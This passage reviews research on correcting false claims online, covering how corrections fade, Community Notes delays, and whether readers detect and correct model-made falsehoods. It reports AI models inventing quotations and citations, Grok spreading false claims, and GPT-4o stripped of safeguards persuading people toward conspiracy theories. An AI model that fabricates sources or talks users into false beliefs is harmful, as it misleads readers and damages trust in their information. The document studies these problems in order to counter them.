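The effect of even a well-timed correction fades. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) asked 351 people to rate headlines before a correction, straight after it and a week later. Another 369 people did the same, but gave their final ratings after a month. Most of the topics were unfamiliar to participants. One false headline, for example, put the rise in gasoline prices in the first half of 2018 at 25%, when the true figure was 15%.

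The corrections took three forms. One repeated the false detail with a label saying it was false, another gave only the true detail, and the third gave the false detail followed by the true one. Belief fell immediately after all three, then gradually rose. After a month, people on average still believed the corrected headlines less than uncorrected ones, by at least 0.2 standard deviations.

The version with both details lasted best. Repeating only the false detail worked about as well at first, but lost more of its effect over the month. Reading time may explain part of the difference, since people saw the version with both details for 16 seconds and the others for eight.

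Belief stayed low when people remained certain that they had seen a correction. When they were certain at first but not a month later, belief returned to about its starting level. This fits the idea that forgetting the correction brings the false belief back. The causation could also run in reverse, because someone who still doubts a headline might infer that it had been corrected. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a two-week study of warnings on political headlines, the warnings also helped briefly before bias returned.

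For this reason, corrections of some model fabrications may be less durable. A user who corrected Grok about the elevator video could name the true place and date, Yaroslavl in August 2021. An invented quotation usually has no true version to replace it, so a user can only say that the supposed speaker never said it. If the results of the headline experiments apply here, readers will forget that kind of correction sooner.

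### How long a note takes

The answer to the second question, about spread, depends on display delay, the time between when a post is published and when a correction publicly appears on it. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), reports a median delay of 15.6 hours for Community Notes on English-language posts between March 2024 and March 2025.

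Other estimates are similar. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts*, found a median of 14.3 hours for roughly the year before December 2023. ISD suggests that notes may have become slower since then, but a 1.3-hour gap between two different samples is weak evidence. In the data that Chuai and colleagues collected up to June 2024, the median was 18.1 hours. The mean was much higher, at 62.9 hours, because some notes appeared days after the post.

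A correction has to wait for someone to propose the first note and then for raters to reach a verdict. For notes on health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median of 6.1 to 7.1 hours for the first stage, depending on whether the post contained images or video, and 6.4 to 7.3 hours for the second. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports 10.4 hours for the first stage and 7.2 for the second. First notes on synthetic media tend to take even longer. AI writers can shorten the first stage, and one of them now proposes the first note on 60% of posts, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), but people still have to rate the draft.

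X has tried to speed up the second stage too, by rebuilding its scoring system. Engadget's *X is trying to make Community Notes faster with 'lightning notes'* reported that notes could then appear less than 20 minutes after a post. That is the best case, and a typical note takes far longer.

Delays can be much worse in a crisis. ISD's sample from Hurricanes Helene and Milton had 50 false or harmful posts, with more than 111 million views in total. Public notes appeared on five of them, after a median of 46 hours. Five is too few for a precise estimate. ISD notes that false claims about the relief effort encouraged people to refuse help from the agencies, and a note that appears two days later is too late for someone who has to decide today whether to accept that help.

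### How much sharing is left to prevent

The effect of notes on the total sharing of false posts depends on three things:

total reduction = share of false posts noted × cut in later sharing × share of sharing still to come

For the cut in later sharing, we use the 61% that Chuai and colleagues estimated for posts on X. For the last term, we assume that the remaining sharing halves every five hours. This roughly matches a post's first hours in the data from Renault and colleagues, where half of all retweets came in the first five hours.

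After 15 hours, the sharing still to come has halved three times, to 12.5% of the post's total. A note added then prevents 0.61 × 12.5%, or about 8%, of all the sharing the post would have had. At two hours, 76% of the sharing is still to come, so a note prevents about 46%.

| Note appears after | Sharing still to come | Reduction for a noted post | Reduction across all false posts if one in ten gets a note |
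|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 76% | 46% | 4.6% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 31% | 3.1% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 15 hours | 12.5% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 24 hours | 4% | 2% | 0.2% |

*An illustration, assuming that remaining sharing halves every five hours, a note cuts later sharing by 61%, and noted posts are as widely shared as other false posts.*

The one-in-ten figure comes from ISD's hurricane sample. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure, with 13.55% of posts that had at least one proposed note ever getting a public one. The share of all false posts that get a public note could be lower, since nobody proposes a note on many of them.

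On these assumptions, showing notes five hours sooner does as much good as doubling the number of posts with notes. But speeding up notes doesn't help when raters can't agree. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a rumour spread on X that one candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. Contributors wrote fifty notes against it and X displayed none of them, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026). Speed also trades off against accuracy, because waiting for raters to agree keeps out many bad notes.

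### How well the example fits real posts

Chuai and colleagues ran a more detailed version of this calculation, using each post's actual repost history. They estimate that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3%, close to the 46% in the example. For notes that appeared more than 24 hours after the post, the reduction was not statistically significant.

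The example seems to underestimate how much sharing notes prevent at their actual speed. It gives a reduction of 8% for a delay of 15 hours, but Chuai and colleagues found an average reduction of 14.9% with a longer median delay. One reason is that delays vary, and fast notes raise the average reduction far more than slow notes lower it. If one note appears after 2 hours and another after 28, their average delay is 15 hours, but they prevent 46% and 1% of sharing, an average of about 24%.

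Sharing also slows more gradually than in the example. Renault and colleagues found that about 20% of retweets were still to come after 16 hours, while halving every five hours would leave only 11%. With 20% left, a note would prevent about 12% of the total. They also found that notes appear sooner on highly visible posts, which have more sharing to prevent.

The 61% reduction also varies with the timing of the note. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* reports that notes that appeared 4 to 8 hours after a post cut later reposts by 68.0%, compared with 46.1% for notes that appeared after 20 to 24 hours. The posts may have differed in other ways, but if timing explains the gap, an early note prevents more reposts because more are still to come and it stops a larger share of them.

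### Replies arrive first

An ordinary reply doesn't have to wait for raters. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search the 2.2 million replies from the study of moral outrage for those that challenged the post and gave a reason or evidence. The median time to the first such reply was 0.1 hours, or six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours before a contributor even drafted a note. By the 9.7-hour mark, posts had a mean of about 70 corrective replies and a median of 15.5.

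The six-minute figure is probably too low. Judging by the model's reported scores, roughly a third of the replies it picked out were not corrections, and with an average of about 1,200 replies per post, the first one it picked could easily be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues also looked at replies that linked to a fact-checking site, which are harder to misclassify. Only about half of those came before the first draft of a note, and only 359 of the 1,841 posts had any such replies. Quick replies probably rely on what users already know or can see, like the Russian lettering on the hospital uniforms.

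Still, a weak correction can prevent as much sharing as a stronger one that comes later. At six minutes, nearly all of a post's sharing is still to come, so in the example a reply posted then would have to cut later sharing by only about 8% to prevent as much as a note at 15 hours. But if only a quarter of readers saw the reply, it would have to cut sharing among them by about 31%. That would be a large effect for a comment that lowers belief by a tenth of a point, and none of the field studies has measured how a single reply affects a post's spread.

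### What a late correction can still do

A note that comes too late to prevent much sharing may still reach many readers. Slaughter and colleagues found that total views fell by 5.5% and views after the note fell by 13.5%. These figures imply that about 40% of views were still to come when the average note appeared (5.5 ÷ 13.5), compared with about a quarter of reposts. More than a million views per post therefore came after the note, although some viewers will have scrolled past it.

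Those posts were unusually popular, with nearly three million views each. An ordinary post loses its audience much sooner. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, estimated that the median tweet gets half its views within about 80 minutes, and that around 95% of tweets get hardly any views after 24 hours. For most tweets, a note added the next day would reach almost nobody.

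Search results and links can bring in readers long after that. These readers see the claim and the correction together, much like the people in Brashier and colleagues' experiment who saw a tag alongside each headline. Those people still believed the false headlines less a week later. People who read the post before the note appeared don't get this benefit unless they come back.

A late correction can still help when people copy the original post. A note on that post doesn't automatically appear with a screenshot on another platform, but anyone who recognises the claim there can reuse the note's explanation and sources. If someone posts a copy the next day, a reader can put the same correction under it within minutes, even if the correction came 15 hours late for the original.

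How soon a correction must arrive depends on how long the falsehood can do harm. A rumour about where to find shelter matters for a day or two. The invented quotations in the Ars Technica article could have come up whenever someone searched for Scott Shambaugh's name, so a correction a week later would still have been in time for most of those searches.

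## Do corrections work when the falsehood came from a model?

Corrections probably do work on falsehoods that came from a model. In several experiments, people relied less on AI-made falsehoods after reading a specific correction, and knowing that a model had written a claim did little to protect them from it. But researchers supplied the corrections, and they had usually asked a model for the falsehoods or scripted them. Nobody seems to have tested whether an ordinary user's reply works as well on a model fabrication as on one written by a person.

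### A misleading article by ChatGPT

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence, from two experiments with 1,223 American adults in total. In the first, ChatGPT wrote a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some people read it under ChatGPT's name and others under that of an invented author, Alex Kennedy. A control group read about a retiring radio host. Everyone then rated seven statements about the policy from 0 to 10, including one that lower taxes for high earners would benefit all of society.

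The article shifted people's views whichever name it carried. Some of those who saw ChatGPT's name also read a passage explaining that AI tools repeat human biases and can state plain falsehoods. This was a form of inoculation, or warning people about a deception before they meet it. The passage lowered their general trust in AI-generated information, but they relied on the article about as much as people who got no warning. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect on people's general trust or their reliance on the article.

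Perhaps the warned readers were suspicious but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong. Spearing and colleagues therefore added a debunking in the second experiment. They also had ChatGPT invent experts, statistics and quotations, including a Professor Michael Roberts who had supposedly shown that tax incentives raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. After the article, some people read a 77-word note saying that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and that the evidence was largely incorrect. The note also summarised the main criticisms of trickle-down economics.

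| Added to the ChatGPT article | Fall in reliance | Influence remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.85 |
| Warning about AI beforehand | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.60 |
| Debunking afterwards | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.20 (not significant) |

*Second experiment, in standard deviations. "Influence remaining" is the difference from the control group. Spearing and colleagues report the 0.25 and the 0.36; the other figures are estimates from their test statistics.*

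The debunking undid a little over two-fifths of the article's influence. Its effect of 0.36 standard deviations is close to the average of 0.40 in the meta-analysis of health corrections on social media. The warning alone had no significant effect, but its effect also didn't differ significantly from the debunking's (p = 0.41), so the experiment doesn't show that debunking works better.

Spearing and colleagues may overstate their result when they conclude that only the two together eliminated the article's influence. The best estimate is that about a quarter of the influence remained, with a margin of error running from none to about half. The combined effect is also roughly the sum of the two separate effects (0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61), so there is little sign that either strengthened the other.

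A user could combine both elements in one reply by pointing out that ChatGPT invents sources and then explaining what is wrong with this claim. The reply would come after the claim, whereas the experiment's warning came before it. Spearing and colleagues cite earlier research in which discrediting a human or media source afterwards also reduced people's reliance on it, so the order may not matter much.

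The debunking exposed the false evidence and also argued against the policy. The questions measured opinions about the policy, so some of the fall may have come from those arguments. Nobody asked participants whether Professor Roberts existed. A bystander who reads that a quotation is invented only has to judge whether it is real, and might find it easier to change their mind about that.

### Does it matter who gets the credit?

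In both experiments, the article was slightly more influential under ChatGPT's name than under Alex Kennedy's, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results give no reason to think that people discount a claim because a model wrote it.

In a survey experiment in 27 European countries, Stefkovics and Gere (2026, *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*) showed respondents eight headlines about the war in Ukraine. People actually wrote four of them and a model wrote the other four, and half of each set were false. Respondents found the human and AI headlines about equally accurate and were about equally willing to share them.

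Even if people believe the two kinds of falsehood about equally, a correction may reduce belief in one more than in the other. Spearing and colleagues can't tell whether it does, because they debunked the article only when it was attributed to ChatGPT.

### Warnings in advance

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium, has pooled the experiments on AI-generated misinformation in a meta-analysis of 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, the most consistently effective countermeasure was corrective information that people received before they saw the falsehood.

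*A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, by two of the panel's scientists (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026), reports effects of 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations for brief explanations of how AI systems generate content, reminders that the systems make errors, and prompts to think about accuracy.

The weak results for warnings in the ChatGPT experiments don't necessarily conflict with this. The second experiment's estimate of 0.25 falls inside the panel's range, and the experiment was probably too small to distinguish an effect of that size from zero. The first experiment's effect was nearer zero, perhaps because its warning was shorter and had fewer examples.

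*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, an experiment with 400 people, had clearer results. Participants read a misleading AI-generated article about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Explaining beforehand how AI-generated information can mislead reduced the article's influence, and adding an educational activity reduced it more. Neither approach eliminated the influence.

General warnings can also make people doubt true news. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Viewers became more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling true news from false.

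A reply always comes after the post, so the meta-analysis offers little direct evidence on peer correction, even though it uses the term "corrective information". Another of its findings may matter more. People found AI-generated text more credible in recent studies than in older ones, but they were more sceptical of AI-generated images. Many model fabrications are text, such as invented quotations, so corrections may have to overcome more belief than they would with a fake photograph.

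### After a persuasive conversation

A chatbot that argues back might create beliefs that are harder to correct than those an article creates. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first study, 1,092 people discussed their theory with a version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that argued either for the theory or against it. The researchers had removed nearly all of the model's safeguards.

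Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The researchers then told the first group that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted each of its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. In a second study with the standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the rebuttal.

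So people can give up a belief that a model has just talked them into. But a final rating below the starting point doesn't prove that the falsehood had no lasting effect. In the first study, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about six points lower than those who were misled and then corrected. In the second study, the gap was nearly ten points. Some of this gap could be the falsehood's continued influence. It could also arise because the rebuttal dealt only with particular false claims, while the other conversation argued against the whole theory.

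The size of the fall in ratings is a poor guide to what a reply can do. These participants had a private conversation about their own theory with a corrector that answered every point, while a bystander usually gets a sentence or two from a stranger. The participants had also just learned that the first conversation was deceptive, and some may have lowered their ratings because they thought they should. They gave those ratings immediately, before they had time to forget the correction.

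In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues about conspiracy theories, the model's counterarguments lowered belief by 10.7 points even among people with low trust in AI, so blind deference to AI doesn't seem to explain the effect. If the content persuaded them, a person with the same facts might persuade them too, although few users will write as much as the model did.

### When the chatbot corrects itself

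On X, Grok sometimes retracts its own claim in response to a user's objection, as it eventually did over the hospital video. For *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, researchers recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly bot named Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a scripted false statement, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. A correction came later from Drew, from an expert chatbot named Dr. Kerry or from a webpage.

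Belief in the statement fell by 2.8 points on a seven-point scale when Drew made the correction, 3.0 when Dr. Kerry did and 2.6 when the webpage did. These effects are much larger than those of ordinary replies. The corrections were also unusually thorough. They asked people to explain their reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited them to reflect. Every group received a correction, so part of the fall may come from answering the same question twice.

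The study also can't show that the three correctors were equally effective. Its reported statistics imply that the analysis included only 102 people, or about 34 in each group. With groups that small, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

The difference in trust was clearer. People rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 after it corrected itself, compared with about 4.8 when something else corrected it. Many saw the self-correction as a sign of honesty. The study recommends that social chatbots correct their own mistakes, which makes sense for a company that wants to keep its users. Whether this is good for the users depends on how reliable the chatbot is. A model that retracts one fabrication may soon produce another, and people who trust it more may be less inclined to check.

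A self-correction might also spread less widely. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that participants in an experiment by Sun and Pan were more willing to share a correction when it came from a different source than the falsehood. If the same is true of chatbots, a user's reply could reach more people than Grok's own retraction, though the retraction could preserve more trust in Grok.

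Bystanders also lack the relationship that each participant built with Drew. Participants who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more when Drew made the correction, but not when Dr. Kerry or the webpage did. Someone who sees an exchange with Grok in their feed hasn't told Grok anything about themselves.

### Corrections of AI-made images

In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) found no sign that a convincing picture makes a false claim harder to correct. They showed 212 Americans 20 false headlines with AI-generated images and 20 true ones with real photographs. People believed the false headlines more when the images looked realistic or seemed to provide strong evidence. After a label told them which headlines were false, their average belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13 on a scale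 from 0 to 10, and the qualities of the image no longer predicted belief.

The design made it easier for the corrections to work. People did not see the images when they read the corrections or when they rated the headlines again, whereas on social media the picture stays above the reply. Guo and colleagues also told people to base their new ratings on the information they had just received, so part of the two-point fall shows only that people remembered the labels and followed the instructions. A model made the images, but the researchers wrote the false headlines themselves.

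A fake can also do harm that lasts after people stop believing it. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which AI-generated videos lowered support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake, and fact-checks did not fully undo the damage. An invented quotation could do the same if readers accept that the person never said it but still think less of them.

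*No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to peer correction. The researchers showed 1,018 people in the Netherlands AI-generated images that supported false claims about climate change or immigration. Some saw a short correction presented as an AI label, a fact-check or a community note, and a control group saw none. All the corrections called the post misleading and identified the image as AI-generated, so they differed mainly in their supposed source.

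Overall, no source of correction worked significantly better than the others. On immigration, community notes were the most effective, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views, who may trust ordinary users more than fact-checkers. This advantage appeared on only one of the two topics, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The notes were also written by researchers, and no group saw human-made images for comparison.

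### Calling a post "AI-generated" or calling it false

A user who suspects a fabrication may reply only that the post is AI-generated. Platforms' AI labels give readers similar information, and experiments on those labels suggest that such a reply would be less effective than one saying the claim is false.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested several labels on 7,579 Americans. Every post contained a misleading AI-generated image that had already circulated online. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Only the difference between "AI-generated" and "Manipulated" was significant. In the second experiment, a label saying that an image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Labels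 that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, for example by sharing or liking it.

The contrast is sharper in the ChatGPT experiments, where a general disclaimer had no detectable effect and the specific debunking had an effect of 0.36. The two corrections were tested in separate experiments with different articles, so the difference can't be attributed to the explanation alone. The result fits the idea that readers who know little about a subject need to hear what is wrong.

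Results for labels on text are mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a UK study with a high-quality probability sample, found that the label made people think an article was less accurate but had few wider effects. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy shifted opinions by almost ten points. It made no difference whether the messages were credited to an AI or to a human expert.

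Even when these labels work, they can lower belief in the wrong posts, because true claims can come with AI-generated images and false ones with real photographs. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested all four combinations with 1,354 people. Labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in false claims but also made people more hesitant about true ones. The labels also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, presumably because those images were unlabeled. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing the use of AI to 433 readers of science posts lowered the credibility of true posts and even raised that of false ones.

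Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested with 877 German Instagram users whether labelling some AI-generated images makes unlabelled images more believable. Labels reduced belief that the events in AI-generated images had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations, while belief in unlabelled images rose by about 0.05. If these effects stayed the same size however many images had labels, a platform would have to label about one AI-made fake in six for the reduced belief in labelled fakes to offset the increased belief in unlabelled ones, since 0.27 × 1/6 is about the same as 0.05 × 5/6. The increase for unlabelled images would probably be smaller if labels were rarer, which would lower that threshold. Even so, the comparison shows that labelling only some fakes can lose much of the benefit of labels.

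For peer correction, this means that "that quotation isn't in the article it links to" is a better reply than "that's just ChatGPT", because it gives readers something they can check. Pointing only to the source could also make readers doubt an accurate answer, as a miscorrection does.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have varied both whether a person or a model produced a falsehood and whether a peer corrected it. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analysed 91,452 misleading posts from X's Community Notes, some of them AI-generated. Contributors object to AI-generated content, but the data don't record whether readers of their notes changed their minds.

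A direct test would use posts containing false claims, some written by people and some made up by models that were trying to give a true answer. Half of the posts would carry a short reply from another user correcting the claim. Model falsehoods would be easy to find, since models produce them even when told to be accurate. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, another model still rated 5.9% of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories as clearly false.

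A test of whether corrections work equally well on human-made and model-made falsehoods would have to be large. Suppose that a reply lowers belief in a human-made falsehood by 0.13 standard deviations, about the effect in the European experiments, and by half as much for a model-made one. If each participant rated one post, researchers would need about 30,000 people to detect that difference reliably. They would need far fewer if each person rated many posts, but the small experiments on AI so far could easily have failed to detect a difference of this size.

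Until someone tests this directly, the best guess is that a correcting reply has a similar, small effect on falsehoods from models and from people. Experiments on bare denials suggest that readers pay little attention to the details of a correction, so they probably don't respond very differently when a model produced the claim. The weak effect of ChatGPT's byline also supports this guess.

However, the prompted falsehoods in these experiments were written to argue for something, while a fabrication is often a detail in an otherwise sound answer, such as a date or a reference. Readers have little reason to defend a detail like that, which should make it easier to correct, but they may also not care enough to remember the correction.

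The corrector's authority also differs. The debunking of the ChatGPT article invoked fact-checkers, and Guo and colleagues told participants which headlines were false. A user who contradicts Grok is a stranger disagreeing with a system that gives confident-sounding answers and that many people on the platform use to check facts. Grok can also reply in the same thread, as it did over Mark Carney, which might undo the correction. None of these experiments included a reply from the model defending its false claim.

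They also supplied the correction themselves, so nobody had to notice the fabrication first.

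## Can a crowd recognise what a model has made up?

A crowd can recognise some fabrications, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and most readers don't. In a recent test with medical questions, each reader caught only about a fifth of the errors in chatbots' answers, even though they had been asked to find them.

Fabrications are hard to notice partly because models write false sentences as fluently as true ones. Invented references look right too, with plausible authors, titles and journals. A reader who doubts an old rumour can often find a fact-check, but a quotation that a model has just made up won't have one yet. Searching for the quotation finds nothing, which doesn't prove it is fake, because many genuine quotations aren't online either.

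Many people look for poor quality as a sign of hallucination. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, and more than half of those described poor content as the main way to identify them. Readers who rely on this will miss well-written errors. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

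### How many errors do readers catch?

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers read the answers section by section and marked errors. GPT-5 also searched for errors. Medical experts and fact-checkers then separately reviewed 834 sections. On nearly all of these, the readers had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

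A single reader caught 21% of the errors the medical experts identified and 20% of those the fact-checkers identified. When a reader flagged a section, the experts agreed 87% of the time and the fact-checkers 75%. Readers' overall accuracy ratings were unreliable, since most of the longer answers they gave top marks contained at least one error.

The 20% may understate how often people would catch an outright fabrication. The experts found errors in about 700 of the 1,741 sections that made a claim, or 40%, which suggests they counted many small faults. Some were bad citations or missing information, which the readers didn't have to look for. But the experts called the error major in 35% of their initial judgments. The readers also had an advantage over ordinary bystanders, who aren't usually looking for errors.

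More readers should catch more errors. If ten readers each had an independent 20% chance of noticing an error, they would all miss it only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). However, people with the same gaps in their knowledge tend to miss the same errors. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), computer engineering students mostly reported hallucinations about coding and other technical topics. They may ask about those topics more often, but they also know enough to see when an answer is wrong. One expert may be more likely to catch an error in a specialised claim than a hundred other readers.

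Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time. But they were describing their own use of AI, and someone who scrolls past a chatbot's answer in another person's post has less reason to check it.

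### Recognising a model or recognising an error

People can recognise that a model wrote an answer and still miss its errors. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), based on research from 2023, found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. Twelve programmers then compared some of these answers with human ones. They identified ChatGPT's answer about 81% of the time but missed the errors in 39% of the incorrect answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and most of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The model was GPT-3.5, so the 52% error rate is only of historical interest.

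People can also doubt a claim without realising that a model wrote it. Participants in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) judged AI-written fake content to be false 75.1% of the time, but recognised it as AI-written only 58.6% of the time. These were deliberate fakes, which may be easier to doubt than a wrong date in an otherwise sensible answer.

This distinction limits what we can learn about fabrication from studies of authorship. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) concluded that people could not distinguish model-written news from human-written news. But they had checked the AI texts for factual consistency, so participants did not have to spot fabrications. About 98% of the texts were also machine-written, leaving very few human-written ones for comparison. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people is about two each, but everyone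 supposedly rated at least five texts.

### References that look right

Even experts let invented references through. GPTZero, which makes AI detection tools, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and identified 100 invented citations in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 66 of the citations as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details, such as real authors with the wrong title. Some had working links to unrelated papers, which would reassure a reader who clicked but didn't compare the titles. Others should have been obvious, including one that listed its author as "Firstname Lastname".

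The reviewers probably missed that one because they never looked at it. For *GhostCite* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, including 30 reviewers. Of the reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly and 80% said they had never suspected a fake one. Ansari's sample contains only citations that got through review, so it can't show how many fakes reviewers caught. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that suspected fakes were less common in accepted papers than in submissions to computational linguistics conferences. Review seems to filter some out, although reviewers may have rejected those papers for other reasons.

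People who notice a fake may not correct it publicly. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 44.4% said they would ignore a suspicious reference or check it privately. Uncorrected errors can become harder to recognise as they spread. Xu and colleagues also found one incorrect title in 16 papers, and anyone who searched for that title would have found what looked like confirmation.

### What happened to AI-made images and video on X

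The largest study of how a crowd responds to AI-made content concerns images and video. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) built a dataset called CONVEX from X's Community Notes. They began with 1.8 million notes marking a post as misleading, dated between January 2021 and January 2026. They used keywords such as "photo" and "footage" to find notes about images or video, then collected the posts that were still online. This gave them 66,135 note-post pairs with images and 86,131 with video.

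The researchers sorted the pairs into miscaptioned media (genuine material in a misleading context), edited media and AI-made media. Each pair got one label based on keywords in the note, such as "photoshopped" or "AI-generated", and a second from Gemma 3, a Google model given the post, the media and the note. If the two labels disagreed, the researchers ran Gemma again with the keyword label as a hint and used the majority label of the three. When they checked 600 pairs by hand, they agreed with 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the category.

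| Media | Median wait for first note | Posts on which raters reached agreement | Notes rated helpful | Over-representation among viral posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made video | 11.3 hours | 36.2% | 81.4% | 1.25 |
| Miscaptioned video | 9.1 hours | 29.5% | 71.1% | 0.97 |
| Edited video | 9.8 hours | 29.9% | 71.2% | 1.13 |
| AI-made images | 11.7 hours | 30.5% | 69.4% | 1.56 |
| Miscaptioned images | 9.4 hours | 28.4% | 66.8% | 0.91 |
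| Edited images | 8.5 hours | 30.4% | 70.5% | 1.02 |

*Results from Chrysidis and colleagues. In the last column, 1 means that a category is as common among viral posts as in the whole dataset.*

The first note took about two hours longer to appear on AI-made videos than on miscaptioned ones, but raters were more likely to reach agreement on the AI-made videos. They could also agree that a note was unhelpful, in which case the public never saw it. If the helpful shares cover only notes on which raters reached a verdict, as they presumably do, multiplying the two columns suggests that roughly 29% of AI-made videos got a public note, compared with 21% of miscaptioned ones.

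Chrysidis and colleagues say that raters agreed "more quickly" on AI-made content, but they measured how many notes a post needed before agreement (1.26 for AI-made video and 1.41 for miscaptioned video), not how many hours it took.

Whether the crowd did better or worse against AI-made video depends on how much the later start matters. If the sharing still to come halves every five hours, as in the earlier example, starting 2.2 hours later leaves about 27% less sharing to prevent. The higher chance of a public note would roughly make up for this if raters took equally long in both cases. For images, the advantage in agreement is much smaller, so notes would prevent about a fifth less sharing of AI-made images than of miscaptioned ones.

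The researchers added up each post's reposts, likes and replies, and counted the top 1% each month as viral. AI-made images were over-represented among viral posts by a factor of 1.56. They made up about 16% of all image posts, which implies about 25% of the viral ones. They drew relatively more likes, while miscaptioned posts drew relatively more replies and reposts. This might help explain why notes on AI-made images were slower, since an argument under a post can alert contributors to a problem.

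### Did visible flaws make agreement easy?

Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that raters agreed more readily because AI-made media contained recognisable flaws, and because notes often cited tools for detecting them. In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) found that some commenters on OpenAI's Sora, where all the videos are AI-made, looked for flaws in shadows, reflections and splashing water. One objected that "Ducks don't have hands." But other commenters said they had forgotten that the videos were AI-made.

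The researchers' test of automated detectors gives some reason to doubt that flaws will keep helping people spot fakes. A specialised detector called RINE recognised 75% of AI-made images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Gemma 3's rate fell from 82% to 62%. False alarms stayed fairly stable, so the detectors seem to have become worse at catching newer fakes rather than at judging images in general. If human raters depended on the same flaws, their agreement should have fallen too, but the published figures combine all the years, so they don't show whether it did.

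The detectors also judged only images, whereas the clear advantage in agreement was for video. Raters agreed on AI-made images almost exactly as often as on edited ones, so there was little difference in agreement for visible flaws to explain.

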